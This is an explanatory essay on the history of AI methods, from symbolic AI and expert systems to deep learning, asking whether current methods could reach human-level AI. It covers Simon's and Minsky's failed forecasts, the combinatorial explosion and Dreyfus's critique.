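# What the History of AI Paradigm Shifts Tells Us About Whether Current Methods Are Enough

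## What does it mean to say that an AI method is sufficient?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people, such as reasoning, using language and recognising what they see. Since the field got its name in the mid-1950s, researchers have tried several quite different families of methods. Symbolic AI led first, expert systems peaked in the 1980s, and deep learning has led since about 2012. Each had supporters who thought it was on the path to human-level AI, a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The earlier methods did not achieve it, and some people conclude that deep learning will not either. Others conclude the opposite, because AI has overcome one supposed barrier after another over the same seventy years. People on both sides often mean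 different things when they call a method "enough".

### The methods, 1956 to 2026

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in his proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The workshop's premise was that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Researchers in symbolic AI took this almost literally, writing programs that reason by applying explicit rules to explicit symbols. This approach was later nicknamed "good old-fashioned AI". For example, the Logic Theorist, which Herbert Simon helped write in the 1950s, stored statements of logic as strings of symbols and searched for proofs by applying rules of inference to them.

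Neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, are nearly as old. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which made the newspapers in 1958, had 400 light sensors feeding about 1,000 artificial neurons that produced a single output, according to IEEE Spectrum's 2021 history, *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In the 1970s governments reduced funding for AI, and the field went through its first "winter".

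Symbolic AI recovered in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and draw conclusions from them. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) gives a toy rule linking excess bilirubin, a pigment in the blood, to high pallor. When a patient is unusually pale, the program finds the rule and proposes excess bilirubin as the cause. Mycin, a system from the 1970s, used similar rules to reason about blood diseases. The market for expert systems crashed in the late 1980s, which brought the second AI winter.

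Through the 1990s and 2000s the field moved to machine learning, in which a program works out the rule from data. People still had to choose the features the program used. Before it could use an MRI scan, somebody had to describe the image in terms like "inflammation". Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, largely removed the need for this. In a network that learns from photographs, the layers nearest the input come to respond to lines, curves and colours, and later layers combine these into windows, doors or street signs. AlexNet, a network with 650,000 units, made deep learning famous in 2012 by winning a contest in sorting images into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 15 percent, and the runner-up's was 26 percent.

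The large language models of the 2020s are deep networks too. They use the transformer, a design from 2017 that estimates how relevant each part of a text is to every other part, and they learn mainly by predicting what comes next. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with 175 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and ChatGPT brought the technology to the public at the end of 2022. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that by 2026 such models could call on outside software and solve research-level mathematics problems.

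### Why "paradigm" is an imperfect word for them

Histories of AI often call these families paradigms, a term that comes in this sense from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, a paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the tools to solve them. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a piece of work so impressive that others model their own on it, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions. In the wide sense, it is all the theories, instruments and values that a community shares. Puzzles that scientists repeatedly fail to solve are anomalies. When enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and there is a crisis. If a rival then replaces the paradigm, that is a revolution.

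Dhar tells the history of AI this way, with if-then rules as the exemplar of expert systems and the many-layered network as the exemplar of deep learning. But Kuhn's idea fits AI only loosely. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he was writing about physics, astronomy, chemistry, biology and geology, which try to find out how nature works. AI researchers sometimes want that too, but they also want a machine that does a job. In *Technological "Paradigms"*, the philosopher of technology Imre Hronszky lists several things that change when Kuhn's idea is applied to engineering. Engineers cannot easily shrink the goal to suit their tools, they judge solutions partly by cost, and rival approaches compete all the time instead of only in a crisis. An anomaly that looks fatal may also turn out, years later, to be fixable within the old system.

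A tool can fall out of use without anyone showing that it could not do the job. According to IEEE Spectrum, expert systems lost their market partly because they needed special hardware and cheap desktop computers undercut them. Bayesian networks and support vector machines, two statistical methods of the 1990s and 2000s, faded after about 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Koch and Peterson's view that the field's standard tests were partly to blame, since they reward the kind of accuracy that deep learning can gain with more computation. Symbolic AI is different because its founders also had a theory of what intelligence is, and a theory can be false. Deep learning has much less of a theory behind it. Nguyen's main point is that its performance is well ahead of anyone's understanding of it.

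Not everyone agrees that AI has had paradigms. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) describes "a field without a paradigm", in which researchers pick whatever questions their favourite methods can attack. That description was fairer in 2011 than it is now. To trace what happened to claims of sufficiency, we can modestly define a paradigm as a family of methods, with shared assumptions about what intelligence requires, that guides most work in a field for a time.

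### Three variables inside "sufficient"

A sufficiency claim is the claim that a family of methods can reach human-level AI with further development, without being replaced. The opposing claim, called a stall claim, is that the family will stop short of some stated ability.

The classic sufficiency claim comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Turing Award lecture of 1975. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), joins them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they proposed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they meant that any such system "of sufficient size" can be "organized further" until it shows general intelligence, which they defined as intelligence of the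 same scope as people's, within some limits of speed and complexity. This definition of sufficiency leaves three things open, and a sufficiency claim about any other method leaves the same three open.

Whether an AI method is sufficient depends on the goal. Newell and Simon's standard was the human range, but people measure that range differently, and Nguyen traces opposite verdicts on recent models to this. One group of researchers looked at the breadth of what GPT-4 could do and considered it an early, incomplete AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, looked at planning and reasoning and ranked current systems below a house cat. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) proposes a more unusual test. It calls for a definition of AGI that doesn't mention present-day human tasks, since prehistoric people had general intelligence and did none of them.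 On that view, a machine could do every office job and still not qualify as AGI. "Nearly all the cognitive work people can do" is a cruder standard, but it is at least testable.

**With what additions?** "Organized further" can cover a small adjustment or a complete rebuild. Developers now connect language models to search engines, calculators and programs that check proofs, and they give them extra rounds of training after the first. If a neural network succeeds by using a symbolic proof checker for its mathematics, it is unclear whether deep learning was sufficient. Forbidding all additions would rule out every method, while allowing any addition would rule out none, because a method's successor could be added to it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) distinguishes shortcomings that researchers can fix within the current paradigm from structural gaps. That is the right distinction,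 though it is often unclear which kind a shortcoming is until someone has tried to fix it. A workable rule of thumb is to classify a system by the part that solves most of the problem. By this rule, a language model with a calculator is still deep learning, but a hand-written reasoning program that uses a neural network only to read its input is probably not.

Given unlimited time and memory, nearly any AI method is sufficient. A general-purpose digital computer can in principle simulate anything that can be digitised, including the behaviour of an intelligent animal. So David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system*, remarked that sufficiency "is a given" if "symbol" is read loosely enough. Similarly, Dhar mentions that a large enough neural network can approximate any function to an acceptable precision. Neither result shows whether the machine would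 be small enough to build or fast enough to be useful. A sufficiency claim worth arguing about must therefore mean that the method would work with an amount of computation and training data that people could obtain.

### What "current methods" covers

LeCun has supplied a good test case. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), reported on 30 November his argument that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. It rests on a piece of arithmetic. A large language model learns from some 20 to 30 trillion tokens (word-like units), which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, or roughly 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so

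16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

By this estimate, a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from all that text. But the estimate compares only raw volume, and each moment of vision mostly repeats the last, so it cannot by itself justify the word "never". LeCun also argues that text captures only a narrow, abstract slice of what people know and leaves out much of how physical things behave.

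Suppose LeCun is right, and someone later reaches human level with a deep network that learns from video. Current methods would then have been insufficient if the phrase "current methods" means language models trained on text, but not if it means deep learning. If it means transformers, the answer depends on whether that network was one, and it might well be, since transformers work on images as well as words. LeCun's arithmetic doesn't count against neural networks as such, and he is himself working on an alternative to language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to found AMI, a firm that builds "world models" meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

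Other critics do mean the whole family. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms "regardless of scale". The imagined video network would refute that claim but not LeCun's. People still conflate the two positions. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76 percent of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) took the result as support for LeCun, but he was talking about language models, and "current approaches" could mean any of the three. The survey is also from early 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

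### Four claims that people run together

Enthusiasm about a method usually contains some mixture of these:

1. The method will keep improving.
2. It will reach human level.
3. It will do so soon.
4. It will do so without any new idea.

The first has the best evidence but proves the least. Scaling means improving a system with more computation, data and parameters while keeping the method broadly the same. Researchers have found that a network's prediction error follows a power law as they scale it up, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the error by the same fraction. If that fraction were 0.9, halving the error would take between six and seven tenfold increases, or about four million times as much computation. A method can therefore keep improving indefinitely and still be too expensive to scale as far as needed, and the curve does not show what level of error would correspond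 to human-level ability. *What General Intelligence Requires* accepts the scaling results but argues that rising test scores are not evidence that a system has met the requirements for general intelligence, because the available tests do not cover all of those requirements.

The third claim, about dates, is separable from the other three. Fortune contrasted a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AGI "could come as early as 2026" with LeCun's statement that merely scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. The two do not strictly conflict, because human-level AI could arrive early through something other than bigger language models. A sufficient method could also take fifty years to produce it.

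The fourth claim is much stronger than sufficiency, which allows any number of new ideas within the family. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence* describes a common position between the two, which holds that the fundamental breakthroughs have happened and that planning or causal reasoning may need a few more ideas, but that these matter little next to scaling. The people building the systems do not seem to be relying on the fourth claim. In remarks collected in *AGI, ASI, A*I*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts only about half of the laboratory's effort into scaling, and John Schulman, another leading researcher, says that "it's hard to know what we need". Outside the laboratories, opinion is split. A Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts found one camp that expects scaling to keep producing improvements and another that expects new models, algorithms or chips to make the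 most advanced AI smaller and cheaper.

### The two arguments from history

The pessimistic induction runs from past replacements to a future one:

1. Earlier paradigms led AI in turn, each with supporters who thought it was on the path to human-level AI.
2. Each stopped short, and another took its place.
3. So deep learning will probably stop short too, and something else will take its place.

Hao (2019) tracked the vocabulary of 25 years of research abstracts in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*. Hao identified a different dominant technique in each decade since the 1950s and reported computer scientist Pedro Domingos's view that the 2020s "should be no different".

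The optimistic induction reasons from past obstacles. Dhar comes close to it when writing that the field's shifts came from methods that "broke through major walls", such as the labour of writing down an expert's knowledge by hand.

1. AI has repeatedly met obstacles that looked decisive at the time.
2. Later work overcame them.
3. So whatever now seems to stand between deep learning and human-level AI will probably give way as well.

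## What did the founders of symbolic AI claim, and what happened?

Both arguments from history depend on what happened to the earlier methods, and symbolic AI is the case people cite most. Its founders made bold claims, including several dated predictions that did not come true on time. But later writers have exaggerated some of the claims, and the programs stalled for fairly specific reasons.

### Solving problems by search

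Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Simon worked through the program by hand in December 1955. On 9 August 1956 a computer running it produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem, according to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992). The program proved 38 of the 52 theorems its makers chose.

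The method was heuristic search. A search program has a starting expression, a set of operations that turn one expression into another, and a test for the goal. In principle it could apply every operation to every expression until one passes the test, but the number of expressions soon becomes unmanageable. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which operation to try next. It can be wrong, but a good one saves a lot of work.

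Newell and Simon illustrated this with the equation AX + B = CX + D. A stupid program would guess values of X and check each one. A better program compares the equation with the form it needs, "X = something", and finds an unwanted CX on the right. It subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C. It solves the equation in three steps, with no failed attempts, because it uses some knowledge of algebra.

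The General Problem Solver (GPS), which the three men began in 1957, made this kind of comparison into a general method called means-ends analysis. Laird and Rosenbloom explain it with a trip from Pittsburgh to an office in California. The biggest difference between the traveller's current location and the destination is the 2,000 miles between them, and a flight best reduces it. The traveller can't board a plane yet, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become new problems, which the program handles in the same way. GPS kept this method separate from the description of any particular task, and it solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river.

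Neither program was as impressive as it sounds. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), an attack on the field, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that the logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. Newell and Simon could reply that they were trying to model how people find proofs, which Wang was not. GPS had a more serious weakness, because a programmer had to supply the possible situations and operations. In the travel example, somebody had already worked out that tickets mattered and the colour of the traveller's coat did not. Laird and Rosenbloom note that GPS never addressed this part of the problem.

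### Checkers and Russian

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with practice. It scored positions on features such as the number of squares a player could move to, and it learned how much weight to give each feature. This learning makes it an imperfect example of symbolic AI, though it also relied on search and on features that people had thought up.

In 1962 Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM called a former Connecticut champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes a much less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later wrote a stronger checkers program. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and both sides blundered in the famous game. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for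 the world championship and lost all eight. Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, gives slightly different details, including one draw in a hurried game, but concedes that the program still could not outplay the masters. The program's reputation survived these losses. In 1992 an official at a Canadian agency replied "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" when Schaeffer asked why the agency had refused to fund research on checkers.

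Machine translation had an even earlier triumph on 7 January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer in New York that translated Russian into English. It translated more than sixty sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, according to The Paris Review's *Amazing Robot Brain Translates Russian* (2015). The organisers used only sentences of a kind that these rules could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought that about a hundred rules might be enough for any Russian sentence, as Macdonald (1954) reported. IBM warned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one. But the same announcement, quoted in CIO's *Computerized language translation started 58 years ago*, predicted working translation in "important functional areas" within five years, perhaps three. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated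 in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes how this small experiment led people to expect high-quality automatic translation soon.

### Simon's four predictions

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a talk he had written with Newell at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years.

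| Prediction | By November 1967 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Wrong | Right in substance, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Wrong | Right, decades late |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Wrong on an ordinary reading | Probably right, but there is no agreed test |
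| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about them | Wrong | Partly right at best |

Simon's evidence was thin, and he admitted in the talk that successful examples were "still very few", according to the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020). Apart from the Logic Theorist, he could point to a program that learned to tell one letter from another, a machine that designed small electric motors, and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He nevertheless concluded that the range of problems machines could handle would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future", a phrase that sets no date. A year later Newell, Shaw and Simon went further in one respect, writing in a passage Dreyfus quotes that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs to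 reach the problem-solving power they had predicted. That is close to claiming that existing methods were enough, though for particular feats and not for human-level AI.

The chess programs of the time gave little support for such an extrapolation. One at Los Alamos beat a beginner in 1956, on a six-by-six board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's own program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Dreyfus was hostile to symbolic AI, but he could quote the three men's own judgment that their program and its two main rivals all played "mediocre" chess. Newell and Simon were right that a computer would eventually beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, but it did so largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, an approach they had called "much less promising" in 1975.

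The closest thing to an important theorem came from Herbert Gelernter's geometry program. W. Ross Ashby, a leading authority on cybernetics, credited it with a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and Dreyfus found that Pappus already knew the proof in about AD 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Language models now solve research-level mathematics problems, so Simon's prediction has come true, but those models are neural networks.

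The other two predictions are harder to score. Simon had heard from "a competent judge" that music composed by the ILLIAC computer was aesthetically interesting, but that was only one judge, and the prediction did not specify how many critics would have to agree. On psychology, Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain that Simon regarded a program that simulates thought as a theory in its own right, and that this view drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. In 1975 Newell and Simon reported that symbolic models dominated the study of problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory. They were hardly neutral, and even if they were right, those areas are only part of psychology.

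In an email exchange the year after Deep Blue's win, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. This is too generous, because the deadline was part of each prediction. Still, he did better than anyone who had said that a machine would never do these things. *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, a reply to the talk, had advised would-be prophets, "Never make negative predictions." This was meant as a joke, but there is some truth in it, because a prediction that something will happen, with no deadline, can only be proved right, while a prediction that it will never happen can only be proved wrong.

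### Minsky, Good and the exaggerated quotations

Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. He made a more definite forecast in 1967, writing that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

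The mathematician I. J. Good gave numbers, and revised them:

- In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.
- In 1962 he put an explosive development in science, driven by machines that improve their own design, in 1978.
- In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would arrive before 2000.
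- In 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years.

The 1962 forecast put the event 16 years away, and the 1970 forecast put it 24 years away. All of these dates have passed. But the forecasts were only about timing and didn't depend on symbolic programs being the way to get there. Good's first guess was also conditional on the event happening within a century.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many such statements to their sources and concluded that AI hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how extreme it was. One example is Simon's remark in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In the surrounding passage, which is about the division of labour, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough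 surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. The context does make the forecast about jobs much milder, but it less clearly softens the forecast about machines. In economics, people can have a comparative advantage at a task even if machines do it better, so long as the machines' advantage is greater at something else. Simon applied the word "technologically" to the claim about machines and "economically" to the claim about jobs, and the technological claim was false in 1980 on any reading.

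A quotation from *Life* magazine in 1970 is less reliable. In an article on Shakey, a robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Other researchers complained of invented quotations, and the article is certainly careless. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined Shakey exploring the moon for months when the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that at the time he had agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could not find that phrase in print before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view too favorably. Either way, the 1967 forecast is damaging enough without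 the *Life* quotation, which should not count in any assessment of early AI predictions.

The best guide to what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. It asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who responded, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said in more than 50. The largest group was right, since no such system existed by 2022, but 59 percent had expected one by then and were too optimistic. The survey was also taken after several disappointments, and researchers might have answered differently in 1960.

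### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon committed to a method more clearly than anyone did in these forecasts. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that such systems are both sufficient and necessary for general intelligence, so anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out on analysis to be one. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, a short general statement that guides what researchers look for and leaves them to work out the details. They also insisted that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false.

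Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of working programs. Researchers had begun with puzzles, games and scheduling, then moved on to language, visual scenes, speech and the control of robot hands. Chess programs had progressed from just playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. The founders said in the lecture that any limits to the hypothesis "have not yet become apparent", and that progress had been slow mainly because the field was small and each new system took a lot of work to build.

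The evidence for necessity was psychological. Newell and Simon had asked people to think aloud while solving problems and had written programs that went through similar steps. Many of the ideas in GPS came from those transcripts. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of competitors as evidence. They did not list neural networks as a rival, and the rivals they did consider, behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, were too vague to show how their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in a complex task.

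This showed that people could write symbolic programs for many tasks, one at a time, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis. It did not show that anyone could organise such a system further until it had the full range of human abilities, and the amount of work each new task took was a reason to doubt it. According to the lecture itself, programs that had to see, hear or move about were nowhere near human ability, and few programs worked at a professional level. One of the two best-known exceptions it named was Samuel's checkers program, which had suffered those eight defeats nine years earlier.

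Almost any method is sufficient given unlimited time, so the physical symbol system hypothesis had little practical meaning without a second hypothesis from the same lecture, that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. Newell and Simon explicitly applied this second hypothesis to machines with limited resources, so it depends on whether heuristics can keep a search small enough to finish.

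### Why the programs stalled

Usually they could not. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, each of which allows about 35 replies. If a program looks ahead by D half-moves (a half-move is one turn by one player), the number of lines it must consider is

35 × 35 × … × 35 = 35ᴰ.

Four half-moves give 1,500,625 lines, and eight give about 2.25 trillion. A machine that examined a million lines a second would take a second and a half to search four half-moves and 26 days to search eight. Faster hardware helps little, since a machine a thousand times as fast would search less than two half-moves deeper in the same time. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and it affects proofs and plans as well as games.

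Programmers had ways of reducing the number of positions to search. The best was alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. Samuel calculated that in checkers, with eight moves per position and a search ten half-moves deep, perfect pruning would cut the work from about a billion positions, which would take over 1,000 hours, to about 66,000, which would take five minutes. Perfect pruning in effect replaces the number of moves per position with its square root, so the program can look about twice as far ahead. The growth is still exponential, and Newell and Simon conceded that selective search normally only postpones the explosion.

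This explains why the early successes misled people. In a puzzle with few options and a short solution, the number of possibilities stays small, so a program with mediocre heuristics performs about as well as one with excellent heuristics. The difference appears only on larger problems. Danny Hillis arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a student in 1974 and remembered the AI laboratory as growing explosively. A few years later the mood had changed, and the simple demonstrations "turned out to be just that".

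Chess grandmasters avoid the explosion by recognising patterns. According to Newell and Simon, they recognise perhaps 50,000 and know what each suggests, so they seldom consider more than a hundred branches. The programs had little of this kind of knowledge, and translation needed far more of it.

One promise at the time of the 1954 demonstration was that the machine would eventually be able to translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework." An apron can be a garment or the paved area where aircraft park. A program translating the sentence from English has to choose between these meanings, and grammar permits both. The word "housework" even makes the garment seem more likely. A reader chooses correctly because people taxi aircraft on paved ground, which is a fact about the world rather than about English. Adding more rules of syntax would not supply that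 fact. The linguist and philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, quoted by Dreyfus, said that the first researchers had quickly solved many problems, but "just the simplest ones", and that the few that remained were very hard.

### What the funders concluded

By the mid-1960s, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. ALPAC was right about the previous twelve years, and it made no claim about what machines might do in the longer term.

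James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed AI for the British government in 1973. He found that the field had not delivered the major impact its researchers had promised, and gave the combinatorial explosion as a main reason. The government used his report as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. American funding also became scarcer, partly because an unrelated law, the Mansfield Amendment, required the Defense Department's research agency to favour work with a military purpose over basic research. Historians disagree about whether the whole decade was an AI winter. Nils Nilsson, himself an AI researcher, dates the start of a boom to 1975.

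That boom was in narrower programs. Nilsson writes that during the 1970s the field turned from general problem solvers to expert programs, partly because building a general intelligent system had proved "very hard". Newell kept to the original goal. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) records that after the Logic Theorist, GPS and the chess program, he concentrated on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept these programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. He was still working on that theory in the last decade of his life, with a new symbolic system called Soar.

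## What did Dreyfus argue, and how did AI researchers reply?

Newell treated the inflexibility of the early programs as a fault that better programs could fix. Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought it came from trying to get intelligence out of digital computers at all. He gave a talk on this in August 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and RAND issued the written version, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965. His claim of a stall was unusually specific because he sorted mental tasks into those that digital computers would master and those they would not.

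Dreyfus asked whether a digital computer could do the fairly simple things that children and some animals do, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns. He set aside love and consciousness, which other philosophers liked to discuss. He did not think that intelligence needs a soul. The brain is a physical device, and he accepted that people might one day build another like it.

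### Early success, then difficulty

Dreyfus argued that early work in most of AI had gone well but later work had not. In chess, the only improvement he could find since the Los Alamos program was that machines now used a full-sized board, and they still played badly. In problem solving, he cited Newell's December 1962 list of difficulties in organising GPS and similar programs, most of which Newell admitted were at least partly unsolved. In translation, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard had produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954. By 1963 he was writing that choosing the right equivalent for a word from its context remained an unsolved problem, and his laboratory had dropped Russian to study English syntax.

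Pattern recognition fitted less well because it never had an easy early success. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to read hand-printed letters, but a person usually had to tell them which features to look for. Forecasts slipped here too. In August 1957, one researcher expected that within about two years a device could read a whole page at a glance. In 1959, the best estimate was another five years. In 1963, Oettinger thought that for the foreseeable future these machines would handle only very uniform material, such as typescript.

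Dreyfus gave two possible explanations for slowing progress. Researchers might be like someone accelerating towards the speed of light, who needs more energy for each further gain in speed. Or they might face a gap that no amount of the same work would cross. He favoured the second explanation, but a few slow years would have looked much the same under either. He therefore also had to explain why the programs had got stuck, and he looked for the reason in how people do the same tasks.

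### Three things people do

Dreyfus called the first human ability "fringe consciousness", the use of information that a person is not attending to. His evidence was a transcript, published by Newell and Simon, of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an enemy rook has no defender, and only then works through possible moves one by one. Dreyfus said that cues from all over the board make one area look interesting, and the player "zeroes in" on it before "counting out" the alternatives. He thought the player could not have found the rook by unconsciously checking every piece and its defenders, because players consider so few positions before a move.

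Dreyfus argued that people can also tell what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. Newell and Simon had compared GPS with a person solving the same logic problem. The person realised that an earlier step should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression, and went back to correct it. Nothing in GPS corresponded to this. For another program, which made plans before solving logic problems, Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves divided the twelve available operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran. Dreyfus thought that making this division was the part that took insight.

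The last ability was "ambiguity tolerance". "Stand near me" means something different to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, for whom a mile might be near enough. The phrase is still vague once the listener knows the situation, but it is precise enough to get the right result. Dreyfus added that recognising a face or an artist's style takes all three abilities. Someone who identifies an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne compares it with a typical Cézanne, and may be unable to list any features that every Cézanne shares.

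### Three traps for a program

From these abilities Dreyfus derived three ways in which a program without them would fail.

He illustrated the endless list with a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past performance, and Dreyfus granted that a machine restricted to these facts might do better than an average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program that examines every such possibility will never finish, and one that leaves some out will occasionally miss the fact that decides the race. The argument assumes that a program can take account of a fact only by explicitly checking whether it matters.

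The regress arises when a problem is badly defined. To work out which facts and operations are essential, the program needs a planning program. The planning program must make the same distinction, so it needs another planner above it, and so on until a programmer supplies the answer. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they start from a vague dissatisfaction and often discover what they wanted only when they find what relieves it. He assumed that a program must have definite goals before it starts, and that it could not learn what is essential because learning from experience already required that knowledge.

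The circle is that a word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists largely of other words whose meanings are equally unsettled. Dreyfus found the same problem in defining "danger" in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether its capture would reveal a check, who is ahead and who has the initiative, and defining these eventually requires knowing which pieces are in danger. A person defines "danger" as precisely as the decision requires, but Dreyfus thought a program must either use a crude definition or go round in a loop. This assumes that a program cannot start with a provisional answer and revise it.

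All of these assumptions describe programs that store knowledge as separate, explicit facts and apply exact rules to them. This was a fair description of most AI programs in 1965, but Dreyfus drew his conclusion about digital computers in general. He conceded, however, that such a computer could in principle simulate a brain, and objected only that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. His argument in principle therefore applied only to a way of programming, since his objections to the computer itself were practical.

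### Four areas and a forecast for each

Dreyfus used the three abilities to divide intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context do not matter | Memorising nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Non-formal: meaning and context matter, and nobody has spelled them out | Riddles; translating a natural language; recognising distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" |
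| Simple formal: exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Noughts and crosses; checkers; reading a typed page | Programmable, with more progress to come |
| Complex formal: exact rules, but too many possibilities to calculate | Chess; go; difficult proofs | Programmable only to a small extent |

Dreyfus accused researchers of treating success in the two easy areas as evidence about the two hard ones. Newell, Shaw and Simon had said they designed the Logic Theorist to learn how it is possible to prove theorems, discover scientific laws, play chess and understand English prose. By Dreyfus's table, understanding prose is non-formal and has little in common with proving simple theorems.

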